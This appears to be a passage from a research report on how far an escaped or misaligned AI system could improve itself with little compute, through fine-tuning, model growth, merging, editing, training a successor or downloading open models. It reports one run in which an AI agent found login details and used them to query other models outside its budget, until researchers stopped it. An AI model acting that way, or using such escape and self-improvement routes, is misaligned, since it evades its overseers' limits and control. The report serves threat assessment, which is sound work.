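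In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) made the engineering easier by letting agents pay for ready-made services that train, run and test models. Six leading models each tried to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, which has 35 billion weights, on five benchmarks. The agents could change the model's training data, training settings and scaffold, and could spend $500 on services for each benchmark. At $2 per H100-hour, $500 would rent 250 H100-hours, or about 31 hours on an eight-chip server.

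Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved the best overall results. It raised the Qwen model's score from 17.67% to 50.33% on SWE-bench Verified and from 31.67% to 97.78% on AIME. It made a smaller gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of practical tasks in a computer terminal, raising the score from 10.49% to 26.97%.

These jumps overstate how much cheap training can improve a model. Each comes from one run, and the agents could test their work on the benchmark tasks before submitting it. The $500 also leaves out the cost of running the research agent, which on a small cluster would compete with training for the same chips.

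Much of the gain probably came from the scaffold. The agents' AIME scaffolds, for instance, sampled several answers and combined them. When Opus 5 could change only the training data, the Qwen model succeeded in 6 more of 300 attempts on SWE-bench and 5 fewer of 267 on Terminal-Bench. When Opus 5 could change only the scaffold, scores rose by 17 percentage points on SWE-bench and 12 on Terminal-Bench. But the scaffold-only runs used a different, already post-trained Qwen model, so we can't tell from them how much of the original gain came from the scaffold.

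Training helped in some cases. Under the same scaffold, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's training raised a Qwen model from 34.4% to 60.0% on 30 SWE-bench tasks. An earlier version made malformed tool requests, and the later one followed the required format more reliably. A base model has many such weaknesses, and fixing them can raise its score without making it much better at the underlying task.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents the broader goal of turning an NVIDIA base model with 30 billion weights into the best assistant they could. Each agent had six days, $300 for its own thinking, and 1,000 chip-hours, which an eight-chip server provides in just over five days.

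All ten agents produced a working assistant. Huang and colleagues compared the results with NVIDIA's own post-trained version of the same model on 12 benchmarks. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version, and the worst closed 32%. All the agents started with public instruction data, so they drew on answers that people and other models had already written.

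Some of the progress was very basic. The base model had never learned to end its answers, so each agent first had to teach it to stop. Other problems tested the agents' engineering skills. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 spent seven hours and 39 test jobs on a standard training program, then wrote its own, which ran about seven times as fast.

### Self-improvement compared with a stronger teacher

In most of these tests, the agent doing the research was much more capable than the model it was training. *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared that arrangement with self-improvement. The runs started with a minimal scaffold and Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights. In some runs, the model changed its own weights and scaffold, and each accepted version made the next round of changes. In others, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra made the changes.

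Each run could last up to 30 hours, with 32 A800 chips for training and another 32 for inference. An A800 has about a third of an H100's peak speed, so a full run had access to the equivalent of roughly 600 H100-hours. The table gives results for four goals. For three, the improver saw no benchmark scores and was told only the general ability to work on. For the first goal, it also had to choose what to improve.

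| Goal | Benchmark | Start | Model improving itself | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | GPQA Diamond | 65.2% | 73.2% | 60.6% | 70.7% |
| Reasoning | GPQA Diamond | 65.2% | 69.2% | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Tool use | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 12.4% | 14.6% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Knowledge | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 82.0% | 88.0% | 86.6% | 82.0% |

Surprisingly, the small model did better than two much stronger ones. One likely reason is that it worked for 25 to 29 hours in these runs, while Sol stopped after just over one hour and Astra after four to seven. The table leaves out some results that favoured the teachers. For example, with an open goal, Astra raised the AIME 2026 score to 60.0%, while the small model reached only 56.7% on its own.

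The knowledge run comes closest to continuing self-improvement. The model first rewrote its scaffold, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The new version then wrote 48 training examples and fine-tuned itself on them, reaching 88.0%. But its GPQA score fell from 65.2% to 53.0%, and its Terminal-Bench score from 12.4% to 5.6%. The benchmarks were hidden from the model, so it had no direct way to notice these losses. Qu and colleagues ran each condition once, so a repeat might give a different ranking.

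Scaffolds again produced most of the gains in these runs. Of the 12 runs in which the improver saw no benchmark scores, only two ended with new weights, and in both the model was improving itself.

### New abilities or latent ones?

When a model's maths score nearly doubles after $14 of training, the model may have learned something new or may only have started to use what it already had. Muennighoff and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that the model had seen a great deal of reasoning during pretraining and that their 1,000 examples "activated" the ability. Morris and colleagues' result is even stronger evidence for this explanation, because 26 bytes are far too few to store methods for solving maths problems, so the methods must already have been in the weights.

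Some of the latent ability may come from having seen similar problems in pretraining. Qwen models needed smaller updates than Llama models to do well on GSM8K, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included examples like those in GSM8K. Thinking Machines used a Llama model in some of its experiments for this reason.

Other evidence suggests that training can add more than this. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, small updates recovered most of the gain from full training on easy problems but less on hard ones. A Qwen model specialised in maths scored 13.3% on the 2024 AIME before training, 20.0% with 196 trained numbers and 40.0% with all its weights trained. The exam has only 30 problems, so these scores are noisy, but the average over six benchmarks shows the same pattern, with 37.2% before training, 43.7% after the small update and 59.5% after full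 training. If training only switched on abilities the model already had, the larger update shouldn't have helped so much.

Outside language models, reinforcement learning has clearly created new abilities. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned to play Go better than any person by playing millions of games against itself. But every game of Go has a winner, even between two very bad players, so AlphaGo Zero always had wins to learn from. A language model that never solves a problem has no successful attempts to learn from.

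The two views are closer than they seem, because a new ability can consist of old ones used more reliably. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier tasks raises its success rate on each step to 80%, it completes the task about once in nine attempts. The model could already do every step, but in practice it has gained the ability to do the task. It can now learn from its successes on that task and perhaps move on to a harder one.

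If this training mostly makes existing skills more reliable, pretraining limits how far a system can improve itself, and a system with few chips can't pretrain a large new model. If each round of training lets the system solve harder problems, that limit could keep rising. The low-compute experiments support the first possibility more than the second, but they may be too short to show slow improvement.

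Even training that only brings out latent ability is worth a lot to a system that is short of chips. If training raises a model's success rate from 5% to 80%, the model needs an average of 1.25 attempts per success instead of 20, so the same chips can do 16 times as much work. The system could also use the skill on tasks where it can't reliably tell a good attempt from a bad one.

### What more compute buys

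In these experiments, using more compute often made little difference. In RSI Arena, the number of chip-hours an agent used had almost no correlation with its model's benchmark progress (−0.01). Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 19 chip-hours and closed 41% of the gap, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 999 and closed the same share. In RSIGym, Meng and colleagues examined ten cases in which an agent had compared a more heavily trained version of a model with a less trained or untrained one. The more heavily trained version scored lower in eight. They also doubled the budget to $1,000 for four combinations of agent and benchmark. Three scores improved, two of them by less than three points, and one fell by six.

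These results are good news for a small system, but they mainly show that the agents were limited by their data and methods. With good data, more training can still help. Muennighoff and colleagues note that DeepSeek fine-tuned a model the same size as their s1 on 800,000 examples, and that this model scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 50.0% for s1 without the extra thinking.

The length of the task may matter most for reinforcement learning. Suppose a system makes 320,000 attempts, as in Thinking Machines' maths experiment, and each takes 2,000 tokens. By the earlier estimate for GPT-OSS-120B, an eight-chip server writes about 160 million tokens an hour, so it would finish in four hours. If each attempt were a long programming or research task that took a million tokens, the server would need 83 days, and a cluster with 1,000 chips would need 16 hours. These times leave out the training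 itself and any experiments that the tasks involve.

The longer attempts would still provide only about one bit of information each if the system scored just the final result. Thinking Machines points out that other methods might extract more, such as training a model to predict what will happen after each action. Without such a method, a single server could practise short problems with little compute but would learn slowly from the long projects that make up AI research.

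### Catching up and moving ahead

The largest gains in this section came from weak starting points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base had no post-training and only a minimal scaffold. People already knew how to greatly improve such a model, and stronger models were available to write its training data. But the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) has already spent heavily on post-training, so the easy gains are probably gone. A frontier model also has no stronger model to copy. Yang and colleagues add that human feedback may stop being informative as models approach human ability.

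The tests give some evidence of what happens after the easy gains. Huang and colleagues gave their ten agents three more days, up to 500 more chip-hours each, and votes from people who had compared the agents' models' answers with other models' answers. Most of the agents' models became more popular relative to NVIDIA's, but their benchmark scores hardly changed, with a median gain of 2% of the original gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version.

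Meng and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B, an already post-trained model, try to improve itself. It fine-tuned itself on 472 examples, and its score on six practical tasks rose from 58% to 75%. But its score on the full set of 37 tasks fell slightly, from 56.7% to 56.3%. The model had treated a lucky result on a few tasks as real progress.

A frontier model would be a better researcher than Qwen3.8-27B and might avoid that mistake, but it would also be harder to improve. None of these tests had a frontier model train itself, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

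Being cut off from other models could make the work even harder. In an RSIGym run without public internet access, Opus 5 spent $469 trying to improve the Qwen base model on Terminal-Bench through training data alone. It collected about 2,600 records of attempted tasks and trained nine versions. The version it submitted scored 7.9%, down from 10.5%. Opus 5 traced much of the problem to a data format that had taught several versions not to reason.

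A misaligned system might not stay within such limits. In another run, Opus 5 found login details for its own model and used them to send requests to about 14 models without charging its research budget. Meng and colleagues stopped the run after 15 successful requests. A weaker system that gained access to stronger models would again have a teacher, at least until someone noticed.

For a system already at the frontier, training with little compute looks most useful for specialising. The system could train separate adapters for tasks where it can check the results, such as writing code for its own hardware. Thinking Machines notes that one server can keep many adapters in memory and use them simultaneously with a single copy of the original weights. Using each adapter only for the tasks it suits would also limit the kind of damage that Qu and colleagues saw, where training for one skill may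 have made the model worse at others.

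## Can existing weights be enlarged, merged or edited into a better model?

Fine-tuning adjusts one model of a fixed size. A system could also add weights to its model, combine several models into one, or edit a few weights directly. All three methods build on training that someone has already done.

### Adding weights without changing the output

Each layer of a neural network contains units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total to the next layer. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) showed how to add units without changing what the network does. Suppose a layer has two units with outputs of 3 and 4, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 6 to get 2 × 3 + 6 × 4 = 30. To widen the layer, we copy the second unit with its incoming weights, and the original and the copy each get half of the outgoing weight. The result is still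 2 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 4 = 30.

The larger network therefore starts out exactly as good as the smaller one and needs further training to make use of its new weights. Identical copies would receive identical updates, so Chen and colleagues added a little noise to make them differ. They also deepened networks by inserting layers that at first pass their input on unchanged. In their image recognition tests, a widened network learned faster than one of the same size trained from scratch, but ended up equally accurate.

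Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared ways of growing language models in *Stacking Your Transformers*. They trained a model with 400 million weights on 10 billion tokens, enlarged it to 1.1 billion weights, and trained it on another 97.5 billion tokens. Depending on the method, the new weights were copies of the old ones, the output of a learned formula applied to the old ones, zeros, or random numbers. The table shows how much faster each model learned than one trained from scratch, counting the compute spent on the small model.

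| Source of the new weights | Adding layers | Widening layers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 49.1% faster | 0.7% slower |
| Learned formula | 48.6% faster | 15.4% slower |
| Zeros | 46.6% faster | 17.9% slower |
| Random numbers | 25.7% slower | 13.8% slower |

The simplest method, stacking copies of the whole small model on top of each other, worked best. At 7 billion weights, a stacked model needed 194 billion tokens to predict text as well as an ordinary model did after 300 billion. Training takes about six FLOP per weight in use for each token, so stacking would cut pretraining on an eight-chip server from about 46 days to about 30. That is a useful reduction, but 30 days is still a long time to pretrain a model this small.

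### Growing a model that is already well trained

Those small models had little training before they were enlarged, whereas an escaped system would probably start with thoroughly trained weights. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studied this case using mixture-of-experts models. Part of each layer in these models comes in many versions, called experts. A small network called a router picks a few experts for each token, so the model can have many weights but use only a fraction of them at a time.

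Their largest run began with a model of 17 billion weights, trained on 600 billion tokens. They doubled its layers and trained it on 300 billion more, then doubled its experts and trained it on another 100 billion. The final model had 70 billion weights and averaged 64.2% on a set of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, 5.6 points above the original model.

The further training took about 1e22 FLOP, more than the 7e21 used to train the original model. The grown model was only 3.0 points ahead of the 17-billion-weight design trained with the same total compute, so more training without any growth would have produced nearly half of its gain. The grown model also uses 5.6 billion weights per token instead of 2.2 billion, so a fixed cluster could produce well under half as many tokens.

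With 1,000 H100s, a system could do this further training in about seven hours. By the same arithmetic, a single server would take about five weeks, but it doesn't have enough memory to train 70 billion weights in the usual way. So modest compute is enough to grow a model to this size, but the model would still be far smaller than a frontier model.

A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues needed proportionally less training. They took a model with 3 billion weights that had been trained with about 1.7e21 FLOP, doubled its layers, and trained it for another 3e20 FLOP, or 18% of the original amount. Its average score rose from 46.2% to 48.5%, though some of this gain may have come from the extra training rather than the added layers. At the same percentage, 1,000 chips would need three to four months to enlarge a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4, and about seven years for one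 trained with as much as Grok 4. Nobody has shown that 18% is enough at that scale, and it may well be too low, because growth seems to help less as the starting model gets more training. A much earlier version of the 3-billion-weight model gained 6.4 points from the same treatment, compared with 2.3 for the later one.

Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this effect in more than 450 training runs. They found that the loss L, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, followed the formula

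L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where D₁ is the number of training tokens before growth, D₂ is the number after it, and the other letters are positive constants. More training before growth gives the larger model a better start, but it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each further token helps less. For example, if that exponent is −0.10, doubling D₂ removes about 7% of the loss above E, the part that training can reduce. If it is −0.05, doubling D₂ removes only about 3%.

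In one comparison, a model with 1 billion weights trained from scratch eventually overtook models grown from half that size. A system with few chips would seldom train long enough to reach that point, so growing would usually be its better option. But the weights most worth stealing have had the most training, and by this formula they would improve slowly.

There also seems to be a limit on how much a model can usefully be grown at once. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) reports that doubling was the most reliable, and that beyond a certain factor, training from scratch was more efficient. Even doubling can take a lot of further training. In *μpscaling small models* (2026), a widened GPT-2 model matched the best loss of an equally wide model trained from scratch, but only after further training that used 62% as much compute as the smaller model's entire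 training.

### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Puigcerver and colleagues (2022) turned dense models into mixtures of experts by copying part of each layer several times and adding a router, which chooses which copies, or experts, process each token. Suppose the original part produces 10 for some input. Each copy also produces 10, so if the router picks two copies and gives them shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the result is 7 + 3 = 10. The new model therefore starts out no better than the old one, and the experts have to learn to specialise through further training.

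The method uses a lot of memory. In a common design with eight experts, two active at a time, the new model has about 6.3 times as many weights and does about 1.75 times as much computation per token. A dense model with 70 billion weights would grow to almost 440 billion, which would fill more than two-thirds of a server's memory at 8 bits per weight. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes a less demanding version, which splits the original part into two halves and copies each half once. The router picks one copy of each half, so the computation per token is about the same as in the original model.

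Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, estimated when converting a dense model into a mixture of experts beats training one from scratch. For a dense model with 1 billion weights, conversion was better as long as the further training stayed below about 4 billion tokens, which one server could process in roughly four hours. The threshold falls as the dense model gets larger, so a well-equipped laboratory would soon pass it and do better by training from scratch.

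### Running the same layers twice

Running some of a model's layers more than once also makes it deeper without adding any weights. The middle layers of a language model mostly make small refinements to a shared internal representation, so a second pass could plausibly refine it further. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) claims "modest but consistent accuracy gains" from doing this without any training. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), repeating layers 18 to 22 of Qwen3-8B improved its answers to questions from six fields, but repeating a badly chosen block ruined them.

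Any improvement from repeating a block of layers takes extra compute for every token, which could instead be used for longer answers or a larger model. *There Is No Free Loop* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) compared each model with repeated layers to an identically trained model without repetition, and to the best use of the same inference compute without repetition.

Repetition helped only the smallest model, which has 0.8 billion weights. Its average score on two maths benchmarks rose from 44.2% to 48.3%. The score fell from 82.7% to 82.3% with 4 billion weights and from 86.5% to 85.9% with 9 billion, but neither change was significant. Repeating layers of Qwen3-8B without training, using the approach of *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026), raised the score from 89.4% to 91.4% on one benchmark and from 76.0% to 76.6% on the other, but neither gain was statistically significant.

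The larger models still had plenty of room to improve. On two harder maths exams, the 9-billion-weight model scored more than 12 points higher than the 4-billion-weight model, while repetition changed the smaller model's scores by about half a point.

Even for the smallest model, a simpler fix helped more than repetition. The model often ran out of tokens before answering, and making it stop and answer in time raised its score from 44% to 54%. With this fix applied to both versions, repetition still added 2.5 points at equal inference compute.

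Sukthanker and Cameron note that models benefit from repetition if they learn to use it during long training. Successful conversions of existing models used tens of billions of tokens, even for models with only 1 or 2 billion weights. Sukthanker and Cameron used at most about 5 billion tokens, so their results don't rule out larger gains from a longer conversion.

### Merging models

Suppose someone fine-tunes the same base model twice, once for coding and once for maths. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model gives a list of changes, known as a task vector. Adding both task vectors to the base model can produce a single model with both skills. Subtracting a task vector can weaken a behaviour that fine-tuning taught. Here is an example with three weights:

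| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Coding task vector | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Maths task vector | 0 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Average of the two fine-tuned models | 2.2 | 5.3 | 0.95 |
| Base model plus both task vectors | 2.4 | 5.6 | 0.9 |

Averaging halves each change, while adding the task vectors keeps them at full strength. The two changes to the third weight have opposite signs, so they partly cancel. TIES-Merging reduces this problem by discarding small changes, choosing the direction with the larger total for each weight, and averaging only the changes in that direction. In this example, it would keep the −0.2 and drop the +0.1. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest, so that fewer of them conflict. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), the TIES merges kept only the largest 10%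 of changes.

Merging takes almost no compute, since it needs only a few additions per weight. Finding a good recipe takes more. An evolutionary search tries many recipes, tests the merged models, and varies the best recipes to create the next generation. The recipes might differ, for instance, in the strength of each task vector in each layer. A search that tried 1,000 recipes on 200 problems each, at 1,000 tokens per problem, would generate 200 million tokens. By the earlier estimate for GPT-OSS-120B, one server could do that in under an hour and a half. The search would also need separate problems to check that the winning recipe wasn't just lucky.

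The largest study here is *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024), which covers models with 1 to 64 billion weights and merges of up to eight at a time. Larger models were easier to merge. Merges of eight large specialised models often generalised better than a single model trained on all the tasks together, even though merging needs no joint training.

Merges of small models show the limits more clearly. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for five specialised versions of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. Adding a third specialist to one merged pair lowered the GSM8K maths score from 56.9% to 53.6–55.8%, depending on the specialist. The score on a coding benchmark stayed the same or rose by about one point, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed.

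### Why the models need a shared ancestor

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can compute the same function with their units in different orders. For example, in one network, the first unit reads input a and has an outgoing weight of 3, and the second reads input b and has an outgoing weight of 1, so the network computes 3a + b. A second network with the same units in the opposite order also computes 3a + b. If we average their weights, each unit reads half of a plus half of b and has an outgoing weight of 2, so the merged network computes 2a + 2b instead.

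Models trained from different random starting points will almost certainly arrange their units differently. Models fine-tuned from the same base keep their units in the same places, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. Researchers can sometimes match up the units of separately trained networks before merging them, but two large models may not divide the work among their units in the same way. If their layers have different sizes, their weights can't be averaged directly.

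A misaligned system could therefore merge variants of itself. If its base model were public, it could also merge in fine-tuned versions released by others. But it couldn't strengthen stolen frontier weights by averaging them with an unrelated public model.

The system could also avoid conflicts between the specialised models' changes by keeping the models side by side, though this takes more memory. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) does this by combining models descended from one base into a mixture of experts, without further training.

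### Editing single facts

Many editing methods treat a matrix in the model as a lookup table. Suppose the vector k represents "the capital of France", and multiplying it by the matrix W gives a vector that leads the model to answer "Paris". To make k lead to a different vector v, an editor can replace W with

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new matrix turns k into exactly v and leaves the results for inputs at right angles to k unchanged. But few inputs are exactly at right angles to k. If k and another input both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.1, the edit shifts that input's result by a tenth as much as it shifts k's. After 100 edits of equal size, such shifts in unrelated directions would add up to about 0.1 × √100 = 1, as large as the full shift from one edit.

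*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found this cumulative damage in practice. As edits accumulated, models gradually forgot earlier edits and got worse at other tasks, then abruptly stopped working, and further edits no longer took hold. Newer methods may survive more edits, but a system with a working scaffold has little need for them because it can save new facts in its notes. Editing is more useful for changing a behaviour, such as refusing certain requests.

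### Can the result be much better than its ingredients?

None of these experiments turned a strong model into a much better one without substantial further training. Merging comes closest, because it can combine skills that some tasks need together. Suppose a task has a coding step and a maths step. One model gets the coding right 90% of the time and the maths 30%, and another does the reverse. Either model completes the task 27% of the time. A merged model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes it 64% of the time, even though it is worse at each step than the model that specialises in it.

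A scaffold could do even better, reaching 81% success, by giving each step to the right specialist. Merging is more useful when the skills are too intertwined to separate, or when there isn't enough memory for both models. However, the system first has to find or train the specialists. Merging makes this training easier for a system spread across several rented servers. To train one model together, distant machines must constantly exchange data, but with merging, each server can fine-tune its own copy independently and send back only the changes, which are especially small if it trains a low-rank adapter.

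## Could it train a successor, or adopt one that others have trained?

A system could also train a new model from scratch to replace itself. DeepSeek-V3 gives a good idea of how much computing this would take. It was one of the strongest models with freely downloadable weights when the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in December 2024, and the company published how much chip time its training took.

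The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours for training the model on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000. The total equals 318 years on one chip. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need almost four months, and a single eight-chip server would need about forty years.

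*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) contrasts this with the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which would take 1,000 chips three and a half years. Most of the difference probably comes from DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, 11 times as many.

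*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a 2025 paper by Josephson's team, mentions doubts about whether DeepSeek's numbers are reliable. The numbers are at least plausible. At six FLOP per active weight per token, pretraining needed about 3.3e24 FLOP, so each chip would have done about 3.4e14 FLOP a second, slightly less than Meta got from its H100s.

The next table applies the earlier budget to newer models. The training estimates and the Epoch Capabilities Index scores come from a data insight that Epoch AI published in May 2026. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

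| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities index | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1e25 | 126 | 20 months | 210 years |
| GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025) | 4.9e24 | 141 | 5 months | 49 years |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 4.2e24 | 146 | 4 months | 42 years |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8e24 | 148 | 6 months | 58 years |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5.0e26 | 147 | 40 years | 5,000 years |
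| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6e25 | 150 | 5 years | 660 years |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a ninetieth of the training compute. So 1,000 chips might be enough to train a model close to the frontier of mid-2025, if the system had data and methods as good as Moonshot's. But Epoch marks its training compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, and it gives none for newer models with private weights, such as GPT-5.5, which scores 158. A system that escaped with weights as good as GPT-5.5's would spend six months training a successor worse than itself, unless its methods were much better than Moonshot's.

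### The cost before the final run

DeepSeek's total leaves out its earlier research and the small runs in which it tested designs and data. It also leaves out some of the cost of post-training, because DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason partly from the output of another DeepSeek model, R1.

According to the estimate mentioned earlier, OpenAI spent about a tenth of its research and development compute on final training runs. At the same ratio, developing and training DeepSeek-V3 would occupy 1,000 chips for more than three years. An AI that copied a published design could skip much of the research, but it would still have to test its training code, prepare data and find settings that suited its hardware.

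It might also have worse luck than DeepSeek, which reports that it never had to go back to an earlier version during pretraining. If a system with 1,000 chips found a serious bug in the third month, it could lose most of a four-month run. A company with a million chips gets as many chip-hours in three hours as the small system gets in those four months. If the small system kept half its chips for its own thinking, the run would take almost eight months.

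### Memory and links between chips

The forty-year estimate for a single server holds only if the model fits in the server's memory, and it doesn't. A common training setup uses 16 bytes per weight, so the model's 671 billion weights take up 10.7 terabytes, the memory of 134 H100s. DeepSeek saved some memory by storing part of this at lower precision, but far too little to fit the model into one server's 640 gigabytes. At 16 bytes per weight, one server could train a model of at most about 40 billion weights, and fewer in practice because training also needs working memory. The server could train a larger model by keeping part of it in slower storage and swapping it in and out, but the chips would then sit idle much of the time.

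When a model is too big for one chip, developers can put different layers on different chips, which pass their results along in sequence, or put different experts on different chips and send each token to the relevant experts. To go faster, they also run several copies of the model on different text. After each step, the copies average their gradients and apply the same update, so they stay identical. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, points out that these methods require fast links, similar chips and hardware that seldom drops out. A misaligned AI using whatever machines it could rent or steal might have none of these.

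DeepSeek's cluster shows how much the links matter. Chips in the same server exchanged data at 160 gigabytes a second, and those in different servers at 50. Even at those speeds, communication took about as long as computation. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and wrote a scheduling program that ran communication and computation at the same time. Without this overlap, the chips would have been idle about half the time. With links ten times slower, communication would have taken about ten times as long as computation, and even perfect overlap would have left the chips idle about 90% of the time.

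### Training across the internet

Fifty gigabytes a second is 400 gigabits a second. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, says that decentralised training usually has less than 10 gigabits a second available, and that home connections often provide less than one.

Suppose two machines each train a copy of a model with 1.5 billion weights. At 16 bits per number, the gradients are 3 gigabytes, and sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second link takes four minutes. If the computation takes 2.5 seconds, the chips work about 1% of the time. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports the same figure for ordinary training of a model that size.

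The usual remedy is to communicate less often. If each machine takes 100 steps on its own before the two average their weights, the chips in this example work half the time, and they can work all the time if the machines exchange data while they continue training. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes averaging them less effective. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* tested one version in which chips worked 56% of the time at 100 megabits and 100% at 200. The model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token, was 19.4 instead of 17.5.

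Machines can also compress the data they send each other. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) describes a model with 800 million weights whose long training texts were divided among several chips. Over 300-megabit links, training without compression would have taken more than 150 days. Training with compression was much faster, and the resulting model predicted text as well as one trained over 100-gigabit links.

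Both of these models are tiny by current standards. A larger model may not fit in one machine's memory, in which case its layers have to be spread across several. The machines spend relatively less time communicating as models grow, because making the layers twice as wide doubles how many numbers each machine passes on but requires about four times as much computation. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) mentions a public run of this kind with 7.5 billion weights, and suggests that decentralised training may have come further than many researchers realise.

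*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes what it calls the largest collaborative decentralised pretraining run so far. Participants, who could join and leave at any time, used ordinary internet connections to train a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The paper says the model is competitive with centrally trained models of similar scale. By the six-FLOP rule, the run took about 4.8e23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s in one data centre could do in two weeks. That is about a seventh of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 and a thousandth of that used to train Grok 4. Epoch estimates that Meta used 8.1e23 FLOP for Llama 2 70B, a model of nearly the same size from 2023.

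Slow links between sites don't make a large training run impossible, but the largest publicly known run over such links is still far below frontier scale. A thousand chips in one place would be much more useful for training a successor than the same chips scattered across a hundred locations.

### Downloading someone else's model

Downloading a model that someone else has already trained would take far less compute. Epoch estimates that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. If the open model must outscore the closed model, the lag rises to six months.

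The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had also grown slightly from its average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

Open models probably lag further behind closed ones than public benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. The forum post *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference might come from outside companies running the open models badly. Epoch's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at about seven months on one visual reasoning test that uses photos of furniture assembly.

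A model several months behind can still be very useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that two open models from summer 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for.

A small system could run such a model. At 8 bits per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, which is slightly too much for one eight-chip server. It would fit on two, or on one if the system stored the weights less precisely. By downloading the model, the system would benefit from 318 chip-years of training without having to do that training itself.

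However, a downloaded model wouldn't share the system's goals. The system could still use the model as a tool, for example by having its scaffold send the model coding tasks and check the results. But before handing over control, the system would have to train its own goals into the model and make sure the training had worked. It would face the same problem with a successor trained from scratch. AI companies find it hard to give their models the goals they want, and a misaligned system might too.

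### How fast training gets cheaper

Training also gets cheaper over time as developers find better methods and data, so a system that wanted its own model could wait.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how quickly this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, C, and assumed that

C = k log F + b

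where F is training compute, k is how much more compute helps, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained by one method at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168.

For example, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Closing that gap with compute alone would take exp(1.05/0.168), or about 520 times as much. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4, so better methods and data must account for the remaining factor of about 165. The models came out 29 months apart, so that improvement was about eightfold a year. Using the Llama 3.1 family's k of 0.12 instead of 0.168 gives more than twentyfold a year, so the result depends heavily on k, which is estimated from very few models.

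Ho and colleagues use many more models and estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold. The rate is about ninefold if they follow the models with the best algorithms at any given time instead of the most capable ones. They assume for both figures that progress is equally fast at small and large scales.

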